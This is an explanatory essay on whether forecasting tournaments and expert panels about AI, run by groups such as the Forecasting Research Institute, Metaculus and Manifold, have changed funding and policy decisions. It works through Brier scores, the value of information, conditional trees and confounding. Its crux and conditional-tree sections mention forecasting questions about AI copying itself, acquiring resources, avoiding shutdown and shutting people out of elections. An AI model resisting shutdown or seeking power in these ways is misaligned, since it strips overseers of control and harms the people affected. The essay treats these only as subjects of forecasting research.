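# Do forecasting tournaments and expert panels change philanthropic and policy decisions?

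## Forecasting tournaments, expert panels and the people who pay for them

Organisers of forecasting tournaments and expert panels collect people's probability estimates for future events and later check their accuracy. Philanthropists have funded many of these projects, a large share of them about artificial intelligence, reasoning that officials, company managers and grantmakers will make better decisions if they have better forecasts. The main funder was Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. More than ten years after its first forecasting grants, people who know the field well still disagree about whether the forecasts have changed any decisions.

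The bluntest sceptic, Abramovitch, held first place for about a year on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* addresses donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, and judges forecasting by their usual standard. Animal campaigners can point to hens that no longer live in cages, and a malaria charity can point to some 200,000 lives saved, but Abramovitch sees no comparable case of forecasts demonstrably improving a decision.

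Josh Rosenberg heads the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which he founded with the psychologist Philip Tetlock and others. He replies in *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop* that FRI's work has informed AI companies' safety rules and that FRI has advised senior US security officials, but that most of the details are confidential. He thinks the other benefits are as diffuse as those of a think tank, and concedes that the impact has been "far from the dream I've long had for it".

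*Why forecasting fails decision makers*, by a former UK Treasury adviser who now directs the Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting, argues that a numerical forecast is useful mainly because it exposes disagreement. For example, two people in the same meeting may discover that their estimates are 40 percentage points apart. Citations and accuracy scores would not capture that benefit, so the two sides are partly arguing about what to count.

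### One question, asked three ways

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. In August and September 2025 FRI asked a panel how likely AI was to solve one of them, or substantially assist in solving one, by 2027, 2030 and 2040.

An expert panel is a fixed group of specialists, often joined by skilled generalists, who give forecasts once or repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes FRI's panel, LEAP, which Open Philanthropy helped to fund. Its 339 experts are computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists, and FRI sought out the prominent people whom policymakers would be most likely to consult. They answer a monthly survey, which typically takes about 45 minutes, and give reasons for their forecasts. Because the same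 people answer each time, researchers can track how individuals change their minds, which they can't do with one-off surveys. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also notes this advantage. Other panels use the Delphi method, in which members see anonymous feedback on the group's answers and revise their own over several rounds.

LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median expert forecasts on the prize question of 10% for 2027, 20% for 2030 and 60% for 2040. For 2030, a quarter of the experts put the chance at 50% or more and another quarter at 10% or less.

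The panel also includes about 60 superforecasters, generalists with top records in earlier scored tournaments. Most qualified by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of the geopolitical tournament run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. In *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Reynolds reports that the superforecasters' median for 2030 was 20.5%, compared with 20.4% for the experts.

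In a forecasting tournament, many people give probabilities for the same questions, and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known. Entry is usually open, and entrants can revise their forecasts as news comes in. In June 2023, Metaculus, a forecasting platform that runs such tournaments, opened the question *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems* (2023), which asked about solutions before July 2025. The combined forecast of 87 people on the question's page is 0.1%. The question resolved No, meaning that no AI system had solved one of the problems in time.

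A prediction market replaces the scoring with money, real or pretend. People trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and demand sets the price, which readers take as the crowd's probability, as Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* explains. Suppose a contract pays one dollar and costs 31 cents. A trader who thinks the event 40% likely expects to gain 9 cents on each contract and has a reason to buy, which pushes the price up. The figure of 31% comes from a real play-money market on Manifold, *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?*

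Markets can move much faster than a monthly survey, but Rosenberg argues that they reward long-run and low-probability forecasts poorly and discourage traders from sharing their reasons. They also lack a good way to collect conditional policy forecasts, in which a forecaster estimates an outcome with and without a given policy. In FRI's experience, decision-makers often find these forecasts the most helpful.

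Small changes in wording produce different questions. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires an AI that works independently and a proof in a peer-reviewed journal. Its 17 forecasters gave a 26.5% chance of this happening before 2030. *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, by the Metaculus user isinlor (2020), asks who or what will solve the next problem, whenever that happens. In late 2025, its 230 forecasters put the chance that it would be AI at 38%. Someone quoting "the forecast" on AI and the prize problems can therefore choose among 20%, 26.5%, 31% and 38%, and none of these figures contradicts the others.

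The rules for resolving a question can matter as much as its subject. In FRI's question, a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute recognizes it as solved. The institute will consider a solution only after it has been published in a qualifying outlet, at least two years have passed, and mathematicians have generally accepted it. After reading those rules, Dan Mayland, the superforecaster whom Reynolds interviewed, cut his forecast for 2027 to 2%, because a solution would have had to appear by the end of 2025. He forecast 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

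In November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's Claude model, proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Clay Institute's seven prize problems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that volunteers who maintain the proof-checking language Lean verified the proof. Within about a week, traders raised the odds that P versus NP, another of the prize problems, would be settled before 2028 from 5% to over 50%. Mowshowitz thought this was an overreaction. The Clay Institute called the Riemann proof historic but withheld the prize until mathematicians understand and broadly accept it (AIAIAI.FYI, *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic*, 2026).

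So the 2027 part of FRI's question is set to resolve No, although the proof arrived in 2026. Many of the experts with low forecasts had cited the two-year rule as a reason. The panel's 20% for 2030 therefore partly reflected how fast the experts expected the prize committee to work, and an official who read it only as a measure of what AI would be able to do would have misread it.

### Keeping score

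The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For N questions with forecasts p and outcomes o:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Lower Brier scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Metaculus' forecast of 0.1% on the question that resolved No scores 0.001², or 0.000001. That is nearly perfect, but it is very little evidence of skill because hardly anyone expected the event.

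FRI's question is a more informative example. The table uses the forecasts for 2027 and 2030 to show the average score under each possible result for 2030, assuming that the 2027 part resolves No.

| Forecaster | 2027 | 2030 | Score if 2030 is Yes | Score if 2030 is No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert | 10% | 20% | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| Mayland | 2% | 40% | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Always 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

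The median expert will score worse on this pair of questions than someone who said 50% to everything if the Clay Institute recognises the Riemann proof in time, and will comfortably beat Mayland if it doesn't. Tournaments ask dozens or hundreds of questions because two answers about one event aren't enough to separate skill from luck.

The Center for Open Science's *Predicting replicability challenge round 2 results* describes calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, as one component of the Brier score. Calibration alone is not enough to guide decisions. If it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but does not help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. The Brier score also rewards distinguishing wet days from dry ones, but it gives every question equal weight, whether or not a decision,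 such as a government's response to a pandemic, depends on the answer.

### What the funder hoped for

Open Philanthropy began making forecasting grants in 2015. It supported Tetlock's research, FRI, Metaculus and several makers of forecasting software, and its grantmakers often wrote down predictions about the grants they approved. In January 2024 it made forecasting a focus area with two full-time staff. Tereick, who led the work, announced the change in *New Grantmaking Program* (2024) and gave the main goal as helping to realise "the promise of forecasting as a way to improve high-stakes decisions". Tereick added that the team did not yet know which type of project was most promising and would probably fund several.

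Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting*, a programme page that at one point listed 31 grants worth more than $44 million, gives the fullest statement of aims. It argued that small groups with unknown track records make decisions affecting millions of people through opaque processes. After a war or a pandemic, nobody can tell whether the responsible institution could have seen it coming, or whom to trust next time. Recording probabilities in advance and scoring them later would help with both. The programme therefore aimed to produce more high-quality forecasts on questions relevant to high-stakes decisions, especially those about global catastrophic risks, and to ensure that "these forecasts are taken into account by the relevant decision-makers".

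Coefficient Giving closed the programme, by then called the Forecasting Fund, on 30 March 2026. It gave no reason in its brief notice, but it continues what it describes as key forecasting grants through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI. According to its record of the fund's work, the purpose was to spread the practice of forecasting and to ensure that good forecasts "were available to inform decision-makers" in areas such as AI and biotechnology. That is a more modest aim than having decision-makers take the forecasts into account.

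### From the question to the outcome

For a forecast to do the good its funders hope for, someone must choose a question that bears on a decision, and forecasters must answer it well. The decision-maker must then see the answer, find it persuasive and change the decision, and that change must lead to a better outcome.

The adviser who now runs the Swift Centre has seen the process fail at several of these points. Senior officials often do not know which risks they should be looking at, so forecasters give precise answers to questions nobody in government has asked. If a submission to a minister contains a raw percentage, the private office or a senior official is likely to send it back as too technical. When the adviser asked officials about large forecasting reports, most laughed and said they had no time to read them. This is the testimony of one practitioner who competed for the same funding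 and admits to some resentment, but it comes from inside the institutions the forecasts were supposed to reach.

Sempere (2026) observes in *AI 2040, forecasting founders, capital allocation, the end of OpenPhilanthropy's forecasting programme* that prediction markets struggle to connect to real decisions and so tend to drift towards becoming casinos. Abramovitch thinks the whole field made the mistake of starting with a tool and then looking for a problem to solve with it.

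Losses at each step compound. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the six steps succeeds four times in five, independently of the others. Then only about a quarter of forecasts (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26) improve an outcome. Perfecting the forecasts alone raises the share only to about a third (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). In practice the steps are not independent, and a funder who starts with a decision-maker's own question probably improves several of them at once.

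### Four grades of evidence

Claims that a forecast mattered rest on evidence of very different strength:

- The forecast was cited: a report, law, speech or grant notice mentions it.
- Someone says it was used: a forecaster, funder or official states that it informed a decision.
- A particular decision can be traced to it: documents or detailed testimony show what the forecast altered.
- The decision turned out better than the one that would otherwise have been made.

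Rosenberg's own examples cover the first three. Major reports for policymakers, including the International AI Safety Report, cite FRI's research. Rosenberg says, without being able to publish the details, that FRI has informed AI companies' scaling policies, which set the safeguards a company needs as its models grow more capable. One public call for grant proposals can be traced partly to an FRI tournament. Rosenberg describes no case in which a decision demonstrably turned out better, and hopes to publish more of the reasoning on whether FRI's influence was good.

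A citation is weak evidence of use because authors cite forecasts as background or to support a conclusion they have already reached. *Powerful predictions*, a survey of organisations that do forecasting and try to influence AI policy, points out that policy work may also draw on forecasts without showing it.

A statement that someone used a forecast is stronger evidence, particularly when it comes from the person who made the decision. But "informed" can mean anything from glancing at a forecast to reversing a decision because of it, and most such statements come from people whose funding depends on the answer. One critic who replied to Rosenberg doubted that the AI companies' policies would have been any worse without FRI, saying that the companies would "probably behave the same regardless". The same critic suspected that FRI's advice may have weakened those policies, because superforecasters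 in an earlier FRI tournament had put the risk of human extinction from AI at only 1%. Even if that suspicion is wrong, showing that a forecast influenced a decision does not show that the decision was a good one. The outcome is not a reliable test either, because a sound decision based on an accurate 80% forecast will look mistaken one time in five.

A forecast's impact on a decision is the difference between what was decided and what would have been decided without the forecast. This is hard to measure because only the actual decision can be observed. Officials and forecasters read the same news, so a forecast and a policy can change together without either influencing the other, and an official asked a year later may misremember the original plan. A note of the intended decision, written before the forecast arrives, would provide much of the missing evidence. An experiment that gives the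 forecast to some officials and withholds it from others would too, though only as an average across the group. In the discussion under Abramovitch's post, a researcher involved in the Social Science Prediction Platform, which collects forecasts of research results, suggested a rougher measure for large organisations. They could find the share of spending in workstreams that use forecasts at all, then ask how much the forecasts changed that spending.

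## When an accurate forecast is useful to a decision

Some forecasts cannot change a decision however accurate they are. A funder can often identify these before paying for them by estimating the value of information, which is how much learning something improves a choice. EA Forum's *Value of information* divides this into the chance that the information will change the choice and the size of the improvement if it does. If either is zero, the information has no value.

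Tamuz, in *The Value and Cost of Information*, describes a decision problem by listing the available actions, the payoff from each action in each possible state of the world, and the probability that the decision-maker gives to each state. Someone who has to choose now picks the action with the highest expected payoff. Someone who can wait for a forecast picks the best action in light of the result. Hence:

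Value of information = expected payoff of the best choice after the forecast − expected payoff of the best choice before it

The first term is an average over all possible forecasts, because a funder has to decide whether to commission one before knowing the result.

### A funder with two programmes

Suppose a grantmaker can support one of two programmes. Programme A prepares for a particular AI capability. It yields 12 units of benefit if the capability arrives by a set date and 4 units if it does not. Programme B yields 8 units either way. If p is the probability that the capability arrives in time, the expected benefit of A is:

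12p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + 8p

A is therefore better than B whenever p is above 50%. The funder's decision threshold is 50%, the probability at which the funder would switch options.

The funder starts at 30%. At that probability A is worth 6.4 units, so the funder chooses B and expects 8. An organiser now offers to run a tournament that will return either 20% or 40%, with equal chances. (The possible results have to average 30%. A funder who expected the tournament to come back higher than that on average would already have a reason to raise the estimate.)

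The tournament would improve accuracy. A calibrated forecaster who gives a probability p expects a Brier score of p(1 − p), which is 0.21 for a forecast of 30%, 0.16 for 20% and 0.24 for 40%. The average expected score would therefore fall from 0.21 to 0.20 after the tournament, and the organiser could truthfully report that the forecasters had beaten the funder's own estimate. But the funder would choose B at either 20% or 40%, so the tournament would have no value for this decision.

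A tournament with more extreme forecasts might return 70%, with a chance of one in three, or 10%, with a chance of two in three. The funder would stay with B at 10% but switch to A at 70%, because A would then be worth 9.6 units, 1.6 more than B. A one-in-three chance of gaining 1.6 units is worth about 0.53 units. The most that any forecast of this event could be worth to this funder is 1.2 units, the value of perfect knowledge. With perfect knowledge, the funder would have a three-in-ten chance of learning that the capability was coming, and would then choose A and get 12 units instead of 8.

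The table adds a second funder who faces the same two programmes but starts at 48%.

| Starting estimate | Possible results | Expected Brier score, before and after | Value in units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% or 40% | 0.21, 0.20 | 0 |
| 48% | 38% or 58% | 0.25, 0.24 | 0.32 |
| 30% | 10% or 70% | 0.21, 0.13 | 0.53 |
| 30% | 0% or 100% | 0.21, 0 | 1.2 |

Moving a forecast from 30% to 20% or 40% improves the Brier score by 0.01, and so does moving it from 48% to 38% or 58%. But only the funder who starts at 48% might cross the threshold for changing their decision.

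The threshold depends on the payoffs, and a large enough payoff can justify backing A even at a low probability. If A yielded 40 units when the capability arrived, the threshold would fall to about 11%, and a funder who put the probability at 30% should back A at once. The tournament that returns 20% or 40% would still not change the decision, this time because both results favour A.

These calculations assume that the funder can trust the forecasts. If the capability arrives in only 40% of the cases where a tournament's forecast is 70%, a funder who switches to A gets 7.2 units on average, less than the 8 they would have got without the forecast.

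They also assume an all-or-nothing choice. A funder who can divide a budget finely between A and B might shift some money when the estimate moves from 30% to 40%, and would then get a little value from a small gain in accuracy. *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty* (Frankel and Kamenica, 2019) shows that some standard measures of information, including one based on squared distance, match the value of information in some decision problem. If the losses from a wrong estimate grow with the square of the error, an improvement in the Brier score measures how much the better forecast is worth to the decision-maker. Someone who must choose one of two programmes does not face losses of that shape, and other grantmakers or ministers may not either.

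### Questions that can be scored and questions that matter

In the example, forecasters answer the exact question the decision depends on. This is hard to arrange for long-range risks. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) lists ten challenges for tournaments about threats to humanity's survival, and the first is a trade-off between rigour and relevance. Organisers can quickly settle a question about next year's AI test scores and find out who forecasts well, but few important decisions depend on the answer. Whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100 matters much more, but by the time anyone can score those forecasts, it will be too late to act on them. Czech ministries that worked with forecasters still preferred long-range questions, which are harder to score.

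Karger and colleagues recommend a mixture that includes early warning signs, which resolve soon and which experts believe are linked to the long-run outcome. Ideally, forecasters learn something different from each sign. The weakness is that nobody can check whether the experts picked the right signs until the long-run outcome is known.

The other part is reciprocal scoring. Organisers randomly assign top forecasters to separate teams and ask each team to predict the other's median answer. The teams can learn within days how well they predicted each other's forecasts for 2050, and organisers can use the same method for questions that no event will settle, such as which of two explanations is better. Karger and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who predicted one another's forecasts were often as accurate as people who predicted the events themselves, but that work covers short-run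 forecasts. Over decades, two teams drawn from the same circle could predict each other's forecasts accurately and still both be wrong about the events.

The most useful questions are about warning signs that are both reasonably likely and informative about the long-run risk. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would greatly increase the risk of nuclear extinction, but Karger and colleagues use it as an example of an event with a probability below 0.001%. A question about it will almost certainly resolve No, and forecasters will learn almost nothing from that. Naval skirmishes in the South China Sea are far more likely, perhaps 1% to 10%, but would barely change the long-run risk.

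To compare candidate questions, the paper proposes an "evidence ratio". Forecasters estimate the long-run outcome twice, once supposing that the early event happens and once supposing that it does not:

Evidence ratio = gap between the two average forecasts ÷ typical spread of opinion among forecasters within each case

The ratio divides the gap between the average forecasts in the two cases by the typical disagreement among forecasters, plus a tiny constant to prevent division by zero. If forecasters average 20% in one case and 5% in the other, and typically differ from one another by 5 points, the ratio is 3. For a question about whether the Red Sox will win the World Series, the ratio is close to zero because the result would not change anyone's view of AI. The formula leaves out how likely the early event is, so a question about a nuclear attack on Tokyo could get an excellent score even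 if an attack is very unlikely.

Karger and colleagues expected policymakers to change their views faster when shown forecasts on questions with high ratios, and suggested testing this with randomised trials. They also thought that if ordinary expert advice reduced a 10% risk of extinction to 8%, better forecasts, questions, explanations and policy estimates together might reduce it to 5.7%, though they describe these effect sizes as guesswork.

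### Conditional trees

Karger and Tetlock later tested part of this programme at FRI. A conditional tree links an outcome to earlier events and shows how much each event would raise or lower the outcome's probability. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried the method on the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

Researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. Interviewees gave their own probability of extinction and then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would change that probability substantially. Question writers turned the answers into 75 questions with precise rules for resolving them. One question is whether, by 2030, AI systems will have shut large numbers of people out of ordinary life, for instance by preventing at least 5% of a country's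 voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

Eight superforecasters then provided the numbers for judging how informative the questions were. For each question they estimated the chance that the event would happen and the chance of extinction if it did. With U for extinction and C for the earlier event, the researchers' measure works out as:

Value of information = P(C) × D[P(U if C), P(U)] + P(not C) × D[P(U if not C), P(U)]

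where D[q, p] = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero if the forecast does not change, and it grows as the new forecast q moves away from the old forecast p. Unlike the evidence ratio, this score is weighted by P(C), so an event that would change the forecast a lot but will almost certainly not happen gets a low score.

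To compare people with very different starting estimates, McCaslin and colleagues divided each result by its maximum, the value of learning for certain whether AI will cause extinction. For example, a forecaster might put extinction at 20% and the earlier event at 35%, and would move the extinction estimate to 28% if the event happened and to about 16% if it did not. For this forecaster, the question has about 2% of the maximum value.

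The researchers compared 13 of their interview questions with ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions resolving in 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative (p = .025, meaning a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in 40 if the two kinds of question were equally informative). Among questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant. Popular questions about AI-made films and language models playing chess scored 0.00% of the maximum. Users of forecasting platforms choose questions that interest them, and the researchers say it is unsurprising that questions written to be informative did better.

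The ratio of nine is sensitive to one person's answers. The top-scoring question for 2030, about AI shutting people out of ordinary life, averaged 3.55% of the maximum across the eight superforecasters, but one person's answers scored 25%. That person gave the event a 0.5% chance and would have raised their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. The other seven must have averaged about 0.5%, and using their average instead of 3.55% would reduce the ratio from nine to roughly six.

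The selection of questions also helped the new method. Most of the 13 interview questions had already done well in a quick screening round, in which the same eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, while the platform questions were chosen only for their popularity. The test would have been fairer if both sets had been treated the same way in screening.

All eight superforecasters also doubted that AI would cause extinction, giving it an average chance of 0.25%. Eleven experts, who gave it an average chance of 17%, completed a shorter survey, and four to six of them answered each question. They valued different questions from the superforecasters. On average, they found questions for 2050 to 2070 about nine times as informative as questions for 2030 (5.9% of the maximum against 0.63%). So the questions that organisers could score soonest were the least informative to the people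 most worried about AI, as expected from the trade-off between rigour and relevance.

The measure also records changes in belief but ignores payoffs, a limitation that a larger sample would not fix. The worthless tournament in the funder example, which moves the estimate from 30% to 20% or 40%, would score about 4% of the maximum, higher than the superforecasters' average for all but one of the 23 questions in the study. The tournament that moves the estimate from 48% to 38% or 58% would score only about 3%, although it is worth 0.32 units. Frankel and Kamenica show that Kullback–Leibler divergence, like squared distance, matches the value of information in some decision problem, but that problem may not be the one a given funder faces.

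Researchers can still use a measure of belief to screen questions for many decision-makers whose payoffs they do not know. A funder with a particular decision in mind could then write down the threshold at which that decision would change, and keep only the questions that might move the estimate past it.

Even the screening takes a lot of work. The experts were willing to suggest questions but much less willing to judge them, and FRI recommends using shorter trees and asking fewer questions per interview. The scores also depend on people's predictions of how they will change their minds. FRI cannot check those predictions until the questions start to resolve in 2030, when it could ask the same people again.

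### Looking for a crux

Another way to find useful questions is to ask people who disagree what would change their minds. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find the source of their disagreement. It recruited 11 people who were concerned that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who doubted that it would. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in effective altruism.

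The participants worked on the project for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would substantially change someone's view of the larger dispute. Most of these questions were due to be resolved by 2030.

The two sides barely converged. The sceptics' median estimate of the risk rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants did not attribute their changes to the discussions, which took place just after the release of the language model GPT-4. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the gap.

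One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and would raise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe to 1% if it happened. The concerned participants thought it much more likely, and would worry less if there were no such finding by 2030. But FRI calculated that even this crux would close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

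Part of the explanation is that someone who puts a risk at 0.1% cannot coherently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising it to 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% risk already accounts for the whole 0.1%. So the further an estimate is below the threshold that would change a decision, the smaller the chance that any forecast will raise it that far.

The two sides also had different cruxes. The sceptics would respond most to evidence of lethal new technologies or of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. The concerned group's cruxes were mostly about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. For each group, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether people they already trusted would change their minds. The concerned group rated the question of whether economic growth would exceed 15% in some year before 2070 as even more informative.

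Some popular topics hardly mattered to either side. The median person in each group would not change their estimate at all if American economic growth were somewhat faster up to 2030, or if a US law required AI systems to be tested before release. The median sceptic's estimate also would not depend on whether AI solved new mathematical problems.

The result is not unusual for this kind of exercise. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

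The remaining disagreement matters more for some decisions than for others. One sceptic in FRI's project thought that policymakers should respond the same way to a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity as to a 25% chance, because both are much too high. If that is right, research that moves the estimate from 25% to 1% would not change what policymakers should do. But an official who would accept a burdensome restriction on AI only if the risk were above 10% needs to know which side is right.

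### What a policy would change

Officials choosing a policy need to know what difference it would make. Conditional forecasts, such as those an FRI panel on AI and biological risk made for a set of safeguards, estimate what would happen with and without a policy. The difference between the two forecasts need not equal the policy's effect, even if both are perfectly accurate.

Suppose that AI is equally likely to turn out dangerous or fairly safe, and that a licensing law would cut the risk of a major accident by a quarter in either case. Legislators can see some of the warning signs, so they are much more likely to pass the law if AI is dangerous.

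| | Chance that the law passes | Accident risk without the law | Accident risk with the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is dangerous | 80% | 40% | 30% |
| AI is fairly safe | 20% | 4% | 3% |

Suppose a law would reduce the risk of an accident from 40% to 30% if AI is dangerous, and from 4% to 3% if it is not. Suppose also that there is an 80% chance that AI is dangerous if the law passes, and a 20% chance if it does not. The forecast risk is then 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 3% = 24.6% if the law passes, and 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 4% = 11.2% if it does not. A minister who compared the two forecasts would wrongly conclude that the law more than doubles the risk. Adopting the law whether or not AI is dangerous would cut the average risk from 22% to 16.5%.

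Statisticians call it confounding when a third factor, here the danger of AI, influences both the policy and the outcome. Karger and colleagues give the example of a steep carbon tax that would work well but looks useless because politicians adopt it only after Florida is under water.

Confounding can also make a policy look more effective than it is. In the adversarial collaboration, the concerned group's median estimate of the probability of catastrophe was 9% if a six-month pause in AI development took place by 2030 and about 22% if it did not. The pause itself may account for some of that difference, but governments and companies that could agree on a pause would probably be taking other precautions too. Participants' written reasons suggested to FRI that most of them were considering everything they would learn about the world from the event, rather than its effect alone.

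The same ambiguity came up when the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) published a summary of the conditional trees study. A reader asked why the experts thought extinction more than twice as likely if AI shut people out of ordinary life, since such a warning might frighten governments into acting. FRI replied that very few experts had answered the question, that this kind of warning might not provoke a useful response, and that the concerned group in the adversarial collaboration had expected lower risk after a series of escalating AI disasters. That group's median was 17% if the disasters happened and 23% if they did not. But in an earlier round of ten-minute forecasts, its median had been 37% if they happened. With so few people and such difficult questions, it is uncertain even whether such warnings would raise or lower the risk.

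A question can still serve as a warning sign without a causal link to the outcome, and McCaslin and colleagues did not require the links in their trees to be causal. A rise in hospital admissions is good evidence of an epidemic, although closing the hospitals would not stop it. It is a mistake to treat a conditional forecast made to detect a risk as an estimate of what would reduce that risk, or vice versa.

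Karger and colleagues propose asking forecasters instead to estimate what would happen if the government adopted the policy immediately, with everything else unchanged, and what would happen without the policy. Since adoption would no longer depend on how dangerous AI turns out to be, the answers in the example would be 16.5% with the law and 22% without it. The difference, 5.5 percentage points, is the law's estimated effect, which officials can divide by the law's cost to compare it with other policies.

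However, nobody can score these forecasts against outcomes. The government will not adopt the law overnight, and if it did, nobody would see what would have happened otherwise. Karger and colleagues propose using reciprocal scoring instead, but concede that two teams might agree because they share a misconception. An official may also need to know the effects of a weaker law that starts in three years, which the forecasters did not consider.

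Ordinary conditional forecasts are easier to score, but organisers can score only half of them. If the law passes, they can score the forecasts that assumed it would and must discard those that assumed it wouldn't. Good scores would still not show that forecasters had estimated the law's effect correctly, even if they gave the most accurate answers available, which are 24.6% and 11.2% in the example.

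Forecasters can also make separate estimates for each level of danger. Each row of the table then shows the true effect of the law at that level, and a minister can average the rows as long as the averages with and without the law use the same 50% chance that AI is dangerous. This removes only the confounding factors that someone has thought to include, and the number of forecasts grows quickly. A policy and two yes-or-no factors require eight forecasts, and a policy and four factors require 32. In FRI's conditional trees study, combinations of four events produced 16 scenarios, and the researchers thought the task too laborious to give to the experts. Even with simpler questions, forecasters often gave inconsistent answers at first, rating extinction together with some earlier event as more likely than extinction overall.

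Randomisation would remove the problem, as it does in medical trials. A foundation with more good applications than it can fund could choose among the borderline ones by lottery, then score forecasts of how the projects would fare with and without a grant. A parliament is unlikely to decide at random whether to pass an AI law, and a single national law would provide only one result to compare with the forecasts.

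## Whether forecasts about AI were accurate enough to act on

A funder who acts on a badly wrong forecast may do worse than one who never saw it. Many forecasts about AI have now resolved, and the most common error has been to underestimate how fast progress would be. The best-documented case is a tournament FRI ran in 2022.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts from June to October 2022, ending shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The experts specialized in threats to humanity such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, as FRI explained in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

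Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed their forecasts in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. FRI rewarded accuracy, as well as written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. For distant events, it used reciprocal scoring.

The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. (Rosenberg's critic quoted 1% as the superforecasters' figure for AI, but it was their figure for all causes together.)

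Neither group changed its mind much in four months of argument, even though participants could earn money by persuading others. The two groups disagreed most about AI, so FRI set up the adversarial collaboration the following spring. That project also barely narrowed the gap.

### Milestones that came early

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Four were about the performance of AI systems, and FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability that each group gave to the actual result.

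| Milestone | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The median superforecaster had expected the Olympiad gold medal in 2035, and the median expert in 2030.

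If the four forecasts are treated as yes-or-no predictions, the superforecasters' average Brier score is 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58 (lower is better). Always saying 50% would score 0.25. The errors are related, though, because anyone who underestimated how fast language models would improve in general was likely to get all four questions wrong.

Over all 38 questions, the experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate. One reason may be that the experts expected more technological change in general, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. For example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the experts had expected $3.50 and the superforecasters $4.50.

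Both groups did much better than educated members of the public. But the typical participant was less accurate than two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but did not clearly beat extending the trend.

The formulas did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, warns that predicting no change can work well until a sudden change occurs. In his example, a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year. During a run of quiet years, someone who always says 0% has a better record than someone who correctly says 2%. Even after 49 quiet years and one catastrophe, their Brier scores, where lower is better, would be almost the same, at 0.0200 for the first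 forecaster and 0.0196 for the second. A decision-maker who picked advisers by their scores could easily pick the one who had ruled out the catastrophe.

### What a funder would have under-funded

The funder in the earlier example should choose Programme A, which prepares for an AI capability, over Programme B only if the capability is more than 50% likely to arrive in time. Both groups' averages for the four milestones were well below 50%, so the funder would have chosen B on either group's advice and received 8 units of benefit instead of 12.

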